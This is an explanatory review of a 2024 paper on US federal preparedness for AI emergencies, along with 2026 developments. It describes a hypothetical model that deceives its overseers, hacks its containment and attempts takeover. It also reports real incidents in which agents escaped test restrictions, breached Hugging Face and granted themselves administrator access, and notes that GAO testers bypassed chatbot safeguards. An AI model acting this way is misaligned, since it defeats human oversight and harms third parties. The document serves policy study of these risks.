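# "AI Emergency Preparedness": the 2024 paper on US federal readiness for AI national-security crises

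## What the paper asks and how it reasons

AI emergency preparedness is the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national-security threats from artificial intelligence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) asked whether the US federal government had that ability. If an AI system began to slip out of its developer's control, for example, or a foreign spy agency copied it, the government would have to find out and alert someone with the power to act while that person could still do something useful. Wasil and colleagues worked through three hypothetical emergencies, found gaps at each step and recommended ways to close them.

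Akash Wasil, then at Georgetown University, was the lead author of *AI Emergency Preparedness*. He wrote it with Everett Smith, an independent researcher; Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies advanced AI; and Justin Bullock, who worked at both Convergence Analysis and the University of Washington. Wasil posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 3 July 2024 and a revised version on 27 July. In February 2025 the authors presented a version covering two of the paper's three emergencies at AAAI, a large academic conference on AI.

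In the first emergency, people lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut it down. In the second, a foreign power steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. In the third, which the conference version leaves out, people develop biological weapons with the help of an open-weight model. Anyone may download such a model's weights, so nobody can undo its release.

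In mid-2024 the US government had begun to watch the most capable AI models but had prepared little for a crisis involving one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of these models to report certain plans and test results. The United States and the United Kingdom had each founded an AI Safety Institute, and both institutes were building teams to test new models, though companies decided how much access to give them. No federal plan covered an AI emergency. Wasil and colleagues noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's yearly National Preparedness Report did not mention AI, though the next edition, the *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024), does. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026.

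President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that year the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

### The federal system for other disasters

Wasil and colleagues started from how the government prepares for hurricanes, pandemics and terrorist attacks. The Department of Homeland Security and its agency FEMA run the National Preparedness System, a process for assessing and preparing for major hazards. It serves a national goal with five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Across these areas, FEMA lists 32 core capabilities the country needs, including cybersecurity, intelligence sharing, firefighting and mass care. Some, such as planning, belong to all five areas, and others to only one.

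The boundaries between FEMA's areas matter for AI, but "AI Emergency Preparedness" does not discuss this. FEMA defines prevention as stopping an act of terrorism. Stopping a terrorist group from building a biological weapon with an AI model would count as prevention, but stopping a system from escaping its developer's control would not, since that need not involve a terrorist. Guarding a model against theft by a foreign state fits better under protection, where FEMA also places cybersecurity, access control and physical security. Wasil and colleagues use "prevention" in its everyday sense, so some of their preventive proposals would fall outside FEMA's prevention area.

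FEMA uses the National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), introduced in 2019, to work out what the country should be able to do. The assessment is based on three questions: which realistic threats and hazards would be hardest for the nation to manage, what impacts they would have, and what capabilities the nation would need to deal with those impacts. The answers become capability targets. States, territories, tribes and large urban areas carry out their own versions. Each jurisdiction then compares its current capabilities with its targets and reports the shortfall, as FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* describes.

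"AI Emergency Preparedness" cites this procedure as the inspiration for its own search for gaps. It keeps the sequence of threat, impact and needed capability but mostly omits the targets. For instance, it does not propose how many hours may pass between a first report and a briefing of the president. Its closest equivalent is a 48-hour window for the government's first steps in the loss-of-control scenario. The gaps it identifies are usually missing arrangements, such as an office or a hotline with trained staff, and nobody could measure them the way FEMA measures a shortfall.

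"AI Emergency Preparedness" says the National Preparedness System has six components but lists only five: identifying and assessing risk, estimating capability requirements, building and sustaining capabilities, validating capabilities, and reviewing and updating. It omits "planning to deliver capabilities", which is fourth on FEMA's *National Preparedness System* page and in the Department of Homeland Security's *National Preparedness System* (2011), which the paper cites. This looks like a copying error. It is an unfortunate one because formal plans for AI emergencies are among the paper's main recommendations and would belong in this component.

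The second error changes the meaning of FEMA's findings. "AI Emergency Preparedness" says that FEMA's 2023 report identified significant gaps in seven of the 32 core capabilities: planning, organization, equipment, training, exercises, capacity and coordination. Only planning is the name of a core capability, although "operational coordination" is close to coordination. The first five are categories that FEMA uses to sort the gaps within any capability. A city may be weak in cybersecurity, for example, because it has no plan, or because it has a plan but no trained staff. Riecker (2023), in *2023 National Preparedness Report*, an emergency-management practitioner's review of the FEMA document, describes the table in question as a summary of gaps across all the core capabilities, with these seven items as its headings. FEMA was therefore not reporting that seven capabilities were weak and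 the other 25 were sound.

Riecker also judged the table too general to be useful. But little of the paper's argument about AI depends on the mistake. Wasil and colleagues later support their call for emergency drills by saying that exercises are a known weakness in federal preparedness, which is still correct because FEMA listed exercises among the areas where it found gaps.

### The method and its three steps

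Scenario analysis is a planning technique in which people write a detailed story about a possible future to find out which facts would matter and which arrangements would fail. Wasil and colleagues adapted it into five steps. First, they name a threat to national security, and second, they describe a plausible scenario in which it arises. Third, they list the ways the government could learn of the threat, and fourth, ways to respond to it or prevent it. Finally, they look for gaps in all of this.

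"AI Emergency Preparedness" reasons mainly through scenarios. Each one specifies what the AI system can do, how cautious its developer is, what competitive pressure the developer faces, how the public sees AI, and how much officials already understand. The paper presents the scenarios as illustrations rather than close predictions. Their detail is useful because it raises practical questions that a general warning would not. For example, if an employee in the scenario knows something alarming, the reader has to ask whom that employee would call. But the reasoning risks being circular, because each scenario assumes how well informed officials are, and a gap in their awareness may simply reflect that assumption.

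"AI Emergency Preparedness" sorts the gaps by dividing preparedness into three parts. Detection means government officials receive information about a threat. Escalation means they recognise the information as threatening and pass it to senior officials. Response means the government intervenes effectively and in time.

An engineer at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day, might see a new model find a way through the security software that contains it. Detection succeeds if she phones a federal hotline and an official takes down her report. Escalation succeeds if that official understands why the report is alarming and gets it to the president's national security staff the same evening. Response succeeds if those staff get the model switched off and its weights secured before it escapes. Any of these steps can fail. The engineer may not know the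 number, the official may file her call as an ordinary software fault, or the White House may have no plan to follow.

FEMA's list already has entries matching these steps, though Wasil and colleagues do not draw the comparison. "Intelligence and information sharing" covers much of detection. "Situational assessment" means giving decision makers the facts they need about a hazard, which is close to escalation, and "interdiction and disruption" includes halting a threat. The categories would need little rewriting to cover AI, but in 2024 no one was applying them to it. The think tank CNAS (2025) divided the same problem into situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response, and included communicating risks in situational awareness. Treating escalation as a separate step usefully exposes cases where one part of the government knows about a danger but the people who could act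 on it do not.

The recommendations are divided the same way, and two terms from them recur in the later debate. An embedded auditor, meant to help with detection, is an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with access to security-relevant information. A trigger, or red line, is a condition fixed in advance that activates an emergency plan, and is used for escalation and response.

Wasil and colleagues rely on published research, government documents and their own reasoning about the scenarios. They report no data, interviews or exercises of their own, so the gaps they identify are hypotheses about how the government would perform. On escalation, for example, they write that it is "plausible" that a staffer would receive a worrying report and not know where to send it. That is a sensible guess about a large bureaucracy facing an unfamiliar threat, but one drill with real officials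 would have provided better evidence.

### Five assumptions, and planning on plausibility

Behind the scenarios stand five assumptions about AI:

1. Progress could accelerate rapidly once AI systems can do AI research and development, because more capable systems would speed up the work on their successors.
2. AI systems could develop capabilities that endanger national and global security. Researchers may be unable to steer progress toward harmless abilities alone, since skills such as software engineering and strategic planning are valuable to customers and attackers alike.
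3. The most powerful systems could be goal-directed agents with world models, that is, internal representations of how the world works. Such systems would make some decisions on their own.
4. Capabilities could grow faster than the techniques for understanding and controlling them.
5. Developers may be unable to control the goals that AI agents acquire.

"AI Emergency Preparedness" argues that if even some of these assumptions are true, there are risks worth preparing for, and that a plausible threat to national security deserves serious attention even without certainty. It does not estimate how likely any of the assumptions is, but it cites expert opinion to show that they are plausible, including a large survey of AI researchers and a public statement on extreme risks. It also argues that scientists may not agree about these dangers until an emergency is very close, so a government that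 waits for agreement may start preparing too late.

The point about timing is persuasive. Hiring inspectors, writing plans and deciding which agency is in charge take months or years, so officials cannot do them in the middle of a crisis. That is a good reason not to wait for consensus, but it is not a basis for deciding how much a government should spend or which threat it should spend on first.

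The three emergencies also depend on the five assumptions to very different degrees. The loss-of-control scenario requires all of them, whereas the biological one requires little beyond the second and some failure of safeguards. If each assumption had a 60% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about 8% of the time. The figure should be higher because they are surely not independent, since a world in which control techniques lag is also one in which developers struggle to control their systems' goals. Still, all five together can never be more likely than the second alone, and a planner who considers only whether each scenario is plausible will miss this difference.

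Federal emergency planners do use such differences. FEMA advises communities to direct resources to the threats with the highest probability or the highest consequences. According to its 2024 report, communities had named cyberattacks as the most likely threat every year since 2019, while in 2023 they chose earthquakes and hurricanes as the hazards that would strain them most. Because all of these hazards are plausible, plausibility alone could not produce either ranking.

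Wasil and colleagues reply that officials who prepare for terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks also work without knowing the exact likelihood or details of what is coming, and nobody concludes that they should stop. FEMA's advice leaves room for this, because planners can include a threat on the basis of its consequences. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review developed the comparison with pandemics, using COVID-19 to show the value of early detection, a playbook of options, rapid response and a clear chain of command. But pandemic planners can make a rough estimate from past outbreaks, and the White House opened its pandemic office in 2023, after COVID-19. No comparable record exists for a loss of control over AI, and showing that officials can plan without exact probabilities doesn't settle whether they can plan without even a rough estimate.

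How much this matters depends on the cost of the measure. In simple expected-value terms, a measure pays for itself when *p × r × L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the yearly probability of an emergency, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of that loss the measure would avert, and *C* is the measure's yearly cost. For an invented emergency that would cost $100 billion, a hotline that costs $5 million a year and averts 1% of the loss is worthwhile if the yearly probability exceeds 0.5%. A programme of secure data centres that costs $10 billion a year and averts 20% of the loss is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 50%.

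Plausibility is therefore nearly enough to justify hotlines, interviews and drills. It is a much weaker basis for some of the paper's other ideas, such as keeping the weights of certain models in data centres cut off from outside networks, or prohibiting the open release of dangerous models. The claim that the government can invest in emergency preparedness "without affecting innovation" is likewise stronger for drills, which leave a company's products alone, than for a ban on releasing a model, which plainly affects them.

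A defender of the paper could answer that losing control of a powerful AI system might do far more than $100 billion in damage, and perhaps destroy everything, so even the expensive measures would be justified if the probability were tiny. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to any other threat that someone can plausibly describe as ending in catastrophe, and an official with one budget would still need at least a rough idea of which threat is more likely.

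## The three emergencies, and why two must be prevented

### Losing control of an AI that does AI research

The loss-of-control scenario takes place inside one leading AI company. Its previous model matched human experts on every software engineering benchmark of 2024 and, when used as an assistant, made the company's AI research two to three times as fast. Early estimates suggest the new model makes it about ten times as fast. At that pace, an official who visited every two months would find 20 months' worth of new research each time.

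In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, each decision seems reasonable to the people who make it. The company's tests show that the new model can recognise when it is being tested, find holes in the software that contains it, and almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. It sometimes tries to deceive them or hack its data centre. These attempts look aimless, but the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were planning a serious deception. Executives put the model to work on AI research anyway because they fear that a less cautious competitor will otherwise build a similar system and overtake them.

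The safety team asks for a slowdown so that oversight can catch up. The executives refuse, arguing that the company needs the AI, its best research assistant, to work out how to control such systems before someone more reckless has an equally dangerous one. A few employees are worried enough to go to the government but do not know whom to contact or what would make an official take them seriously. National security officials have heard of an "intelligence explosion", a sudden and rapid improvement in AI capabilities, but they consider it less urgent than China or the misuse of AI.

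Meanwhile the model suggests ways to secure its own container and to detect deception by AI systems. The suggestions appear to work, though the scientists do not always understand why and cannot reliably check. The company runs thousands of experiments. People stop taking part in some tasks, and in others they approve proposals they cannot follow or have no time to examine. Within a few days to a few months the model far surpasses the best human scientists, and by then earlier versions of it have designed most of the tools for controlling it. Its discoveries win the executives' trust, and it persuades them to give it more computing power and deploy it more widely. When it has enough resources and influence to be confident of winning, it tries to take over.

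The argument for preparing depends on the events up to the point where nobody can check the system's work. Wasil and colleagues also imagine a takeover involving new weapons, engineered pandemics and robots that rebuild the system's infrastructure, but they call this version "quite unlikely". A reader can reject every detail of that takeover scenario and still accept their conclusion that the best time to intervene is before the research accelerates out of control.

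The more serious doubts concern earlier steps. Researchers who think ten times as fast still have to wait for their experiments if the company has no spare chips to run them on, so faster research would not necessarily cause an explosion in capabilities. Poor oversight alone also does not make a system want power. That step depends on the assumption that developers may be unable to control what goals an AI agent acquires.

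### The research speed-up by 2026

In 2024 the speed-up was a guess about the future, but by 2026 Anthropic was publishing figures on it, for reasons given in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. The share was under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the measured work, but it did none of it entirely on its own. Claude studied the tasks and a separate Claude model graded them, which is an obvious weakness in these ratings.

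Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, relates the share of the work that AI speeds up to the overall speedup. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If collaborating with Claude also doubled the speed of the remaining 74% (an invented figure), research would be 2.7 times as fast, about the scenario's figure for its earlier model. To reach ten times, people and Claude would have to do that remaining 74% more than seven times as fast.

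Anthropic's research staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median answer was that the company's newest model had raised their output about fourfold, gentic.news reports, though tokenfeed says Anthropic believes the real gain is somewhat lower. Claude's judgment was also improving. At difficult points in real research sessions, its choice of next step compared well with a human researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). These results put Anthropic near the scenario's first stage and short of its second, but moving quickly.

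Oversight had also begun to resemble the scenario. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' actions, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Anthropic's staff therefore depend on software to pick the right 50. This doesn't mean Anthropic has lost track of its agents, since any monitoring system this large has to sort its alarms.

The scenario's executives refuse to slow down, whereas Anthropic has said publicly that it would like the world to have the option. In its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that small misalignments could accumulate over generations of models "until we lose control of them". The Decoder quotes this warning and reports the company's support for a verifiable pause. But a company can want a pause that binds everyone and still decline to stop alone, which is close to the fictional executives'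 position.

### Degrees of lost control

Wasil and colleagues describe loss of control in its most extreme form. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for milder forms too. They extracted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and graded each on two scales. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm. They used economic impact as a rough stand-in for both, and sorted the results into three degrees:

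- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. It falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

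The takeover story belongs in the strict category, where nobody would be left to carry out an emergency plan. Such a plan would be most useful in a bounded loss of control. For example, a system might copy itself to an outside data centre, and the government would have to find the copy and shut it down while hospitals and banks depended on the same machines. The takeover story includes an escape to a remote data centre, but as a step towards catastrophe, with no discussion of how officials might contain it.

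The Apollo scales also have a gap. Stix and colleagues excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is so uncertain. As a result, the scales have no clear place for the middle of the loss-of-control scenario, when the system has gained influence over executives but has not yet harmed anyone.

But their practical advice fits the scenario well. Researchers do not understand AI systems' capabilities and inclinations well enough to rely on controlling them, so Stix and colleagues focus on where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach, and what permissions it has. For example, the fictional company could have denied its model access to the software used to contain it without first determining the model's goals. Stix and colleagues also argue that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even in a system with no misaligned goals. If they are right, the case for preparing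 depends less on the assumption about uncontrollable goals than the 2024 scenario does. They do not estimate how likely any of the 12 scenarios is.

### A stolen model

The theft scenario begins with the same powerful model, but this time the company is cautious. It decides to stop development for at least a few months while it looks for ways to contain the system. If it finds none, it plans to ask the government to block models above a certain level of capability.

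The company has taken security seriously. It lets only a moderate number of researchers and executives access the weights, runs a programme to catch disloyal insiders, and occasionally has outside experts test its defences. These measures are not enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. US intelligence agencies have signs that other states know about the model and may be planning to steal it, but the agencies have no strong working partnership with the company. During the pause, a foreign state gets the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. It may then lose control of those models or use them to attack other countries.

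A company that pauses development out of caution protects nobody if its security is weak. The pause could even make matters worse, because anyone who stole its model could keep developing it after the company had stopped.

### A model anyone can download

In the biological scenario, the developer is relatively incautious and believes strongly in openness. Its tests show that a new model could help people make biological weapons, so engineers add safeguards to make it refuse such requests. Some of the company's scientists warn that they cannot rule out someone later finding a way to defeat the safeguards. Others reply that the safeguards are robust and that an open model would help defenders more than attackers. The executives side with the optimists and publish the weights. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model makes biological weapons easier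 to develop and potentially more lethal.

Unlike in the loss-of-control scenario, the government understands the danger. The US AI Safety Institute has about 20 scientists studying chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI, and they work closely with about 50 at its British counterpart. National security officials have received several briefings and agree that the threat is plausible, but few know how the government should intervene. Officials had not decided what to do and lacked the authority to do it, so better detection alone would not have stopped this release.

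Tests of closed models, whose weights developers keep private, have since supported the premise that people will get past safeguards. In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that their requests triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and suspended accounts, and that the investigators always got past them with common techniques. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced a plan for an attack with explosives or an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

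GAO did not test biology, and the information in the plans was not new. Making a biological weapon also takes far more than a plan. Some scientists caution that chatbots alone do not make such weapons easy to produce, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The GAO tests are therefore stronger evidence that safeguards fail than that their failure would lead to a biological attack. They also show that keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. But a company that runs its own model can fix a reported weakness or close an attacker's account, and it can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer.

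Wasil and colleagues sketch five more emergencies: an AI that does five to ten years of military research in one year; an AI that automates the work of intelligence agencies; a war that starts because a rival fears AI will undermine its nuclear deterrent; a war over chips or other resources for AI, perhaps in Taiwan; and a coup by the leaders of an AI company. The coup would be a problem for any plan that relies on the company to report the danger.

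### Why copying changes the plan

Officials facing a loss of control may still be able to switch the system off if they act early. After a model's weights are stolen or openly released, switching off the original doesn't affect the copies. Every holder would have to agree to delete their copies, and nobody could be sure that they had. Wasil and colleagues therefore say the government should prepare for these two emergencies mainly by preventing them.

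"AI Emergency Preparedness" is right that nobody can recall stolen weights, but it underrates what a government could still do afterwards. A thief needs chips and electricity to run a large model, and far more of both to build a successor. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government could also guard against biological misuse by strengthening the screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccine production. These defences help whichever model an attacker uses, and officials would need to plan them before an emergency, as they would the response to a loss of control.

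### Guarding the weights

Wasil and colleagues propose several measures against the theft of model weights. The government could order a security lockdown of the data centre that holds a model, help companies improve their defences, put diplomatic pressure on a suspected attacker, or disrupt the attacker's hacking operations in advance. It could also announce that it would treat any attempt to steal weights as a threat to national security. For models above some capability threshold, it could require companies to keep the weights in an air-gapped data centre, with no connection to outside networks. It could confine research on the most dangerous systems to a national laboratory with military-grade security.

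The model for such a laboratory is Security Level 5, from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. Wasil and colleagues list what level 5 protection may involve: security clearances for key staff, strict limits on who can reach the weights and sensitive research, air-gapped servers, isolated storage, hardware with its communications disabled, and stronger physical defences. The fictional company in the theft scenario has some access limits and an insider programme, but its security is far below this level.

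Such security is commercially expensive because a company cannot serve customers over the internet from an air-gapped data centre, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Wasil and colleagues would apply the air gap in particular to models that could automate AI development. Anthropic sells access to Claude, which leads 26% of the company's research. Officials enforcing such a rule would have to decide whether that share already counts, or whether the line should be 50% or 90%.

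The government has so far chosen voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, test defences jointly, and improve the physical and digital security of data centres. The theft scenario lacks this kind of partnership, but a company can decline it. The memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities, but these are for the government's own national security work, and private developers are not required to move their weights there.

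The memorandum also covers distillation attacks, which Wasil and colleagues do not discuss. In such an attack, someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, copying many of its abilities without obtaining its weights. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop this while the company keeps selling access to the model.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and not as "a private business decision". Wasil and colleagues reached much the same view in 2024. The theft scenario gives a good reason for it, since a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing a theft that endangers everyone else.

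### Controlling open releases

Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government either prohibit the release of certain dangerous open-weight models or require a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay below an agreed level. In the biological scenario, the worried scientists had to persuade their executives that the safeguards might fail. Requiring a safety case would shift the burden of proof to the executives, who would have to convince the government that the safeguards would hold. To limit the burden on other developers, the rule could apply only to models that take very large amounts of computing power to train or have particular dangerous abilities.

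The United States had no such public rule by late 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The administration also drew up a framework for AI models, which *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) describes as licensing in practice. In October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

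Even a strict American rule would miss many important models. In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the download site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. A US agency can demand a safety case from an American developer but not from Moonshot.

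As a precaution, Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model, so a user with their own hacking material could try to train the skills back in.

An American ban could still gain time. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. The estimate doesn't cover biology, but if the gap there is similar, keeping the best American models closed would delay the biological scenario by about half a year. That is long enough to fix known weaknesses in DNA screening, for example, but the delay helps only if someone uses it for such work.

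## How the government would learn of a threat

The people who build an AI model are usually the first to see that it has become dangerous. In the paper's loss-of-control and biological scenarios, company staff notice the early warning signs, but the government may hear of them late in the emergency or never. Wasil and colleagues propose several ways to close this gap in detection.

### What developers had to report

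In 2024 the main federal rule was President Biden's 2023 executive order. It covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build or by evading human control. Developers had to tell the government about any plans to build such a model, how they were protecting it, and who held its weights. They also had to share the results of any red-team tests, in which people look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

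The order did not require anyone to run such tests, which led to the problem that Wasil and colleagues describe. If engineers noticed halfway through development that a new model was startlingly good at AI research, the company had to report it if they found out in a formal safety test, but could keep quiet if they found out during ordinary work. Even a company that did report might have been free to continue as before. The rule also gave developers a mild incentive to test less, since they did not have to disclose dangers they had never formally measured.

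Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers might later have to report more, including forecasts of dangerous capabilities, their safety procedures, and how they would shut down or delete a model in an emergency. But none of these reports would be due when the engineers in the example make their surprising discovery. A rule for their case would require developers to report certain abilities within days of noticing them, however they noticed. The existing reporting duties ended when President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

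### Two incidents in 2026

Incidents at two frontier developers in 2026 show how such news spreads in practice. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and tried to keep them offline and separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been getting around both restrictions since May, and an internal team saw some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity took down a company service. The people who repaired it didn't realise that agents had been using it to communicate, and testing resumed.

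Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about a week after the break-in began. The delay had other harmful effects. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

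OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

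| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | 12 May, inside OpenAI | April |
| Company staff first noticed something | Late May | 23 July |
| Company understood what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company told the victims | By 21 July | From 27 July |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Company told the federal government | No date given | No date given |

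Neither company's account mentions telling the federal government, though either may have done so privately. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face could alert officials to a break-in, but could not yet tell them that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not identified the activity themselves. Lowenstein Sandler concludes the same about Hugging Face, but that company had publicly disclosed its break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

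The OpenAI case partly supports the 2024 diagnosis. Employees saw warning signs first, but the news did not reach the right people at the company, let alone in Washington. The Anthropic case is harder to reconcile with the paper because nobody at the company knew about the problem for about three months. An official who interviewed every employee in June would have learned nothing about it.

Both companies had the evidence in their own records. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring of models' written reasoning had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Requiring developers to report dangers is therefore of limited use unless they are also required to look for them.

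### Testing models before release

Government testers can find some dangers without relying on what employees say. Wasil and colleagues wanted them to examine the most advanced models that companies use internally, with safeguards removed. Companies could still refuse testing in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI and its predecessor test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google and Microsoft were among those that agreed that month to give the government access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

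President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second voluntary arrangement. Under the order, officials use a classified process to measure how well models carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the order's 30 days of early access apply only to these. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days.

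The order would miss much of what worried Wasil and colleagues. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was excellent at AI research or biology but mediocre at hacking. The 30-day window also depends on a planned release, although developers may ask officials to assess a model still under development. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so the window might never have opened.

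On 26 June, OpenAI launched a limited preview of GPT-5.6 after showing the government what the model could do. The same day, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator access to one of its internal services. Officials were discussing GPT-5.6, which OpenAI wanted to sell, but the agents ran on other models that it did not intend to release.

The government can pressure developers even though the system is formally voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. A developer that saw this will probably show officials its next product, but it also has a new reason not to disclose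 an alarming internal model unknown to officials.

The June order required officials to design the framework for this voluntary system within 60 days. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they finished by the deadline at the start of August, but that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and remained so in October.

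Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the rules about who should report what. An engineer who can't read the framework can't tell whether a model's behaviour is something the government wants reported.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would make the tests a more reliable source of warnings, but the centres would still see only the models that companies submitted.

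Government testing has caught misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found GPT-5.6 Sol taking two unsanctioned actions while it tried to get into a simulated network. In one, the model used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. This is the sort of discovery that Wasil and colleagues hoped for. But the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also began in cybersecurity tests, so an agency that tests dangerous models needs containment at least as good as the developer's. Otherwise, its tests may cause an emergency.

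### Asking employees, and letting them call

Wasil and colleagues propose that an agency regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. Wasil and another group of coauthors wrote a companion paper on the idea, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (2024). In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares questions but can pursue unexpected answers. Officials would ask which capabilities had most impressed or worried the researchers, how much AI was speeding up their work, and what they thought of the company's safety plans and culture. Inspectors in nuclear power and aviation already conduct interviews about safety.

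Interviews would work well in the earlier example, because the engineers could mention their discovery without waiting for a formal test. In late May 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an interviewer with the right contact at OpenAI might have heard about agents reaching the internet.

Finding the right contact is difficult, however. If five of a hypothetical company's 500 researchers have seen something alarming, an official who interviews 20 researchers at random has only about a 19% chance of meeting at least one of the five. This suggests that officials should choose whom to interview, starting with the people who monitor models for misbehaviour, rather than leaving the choice to the company.

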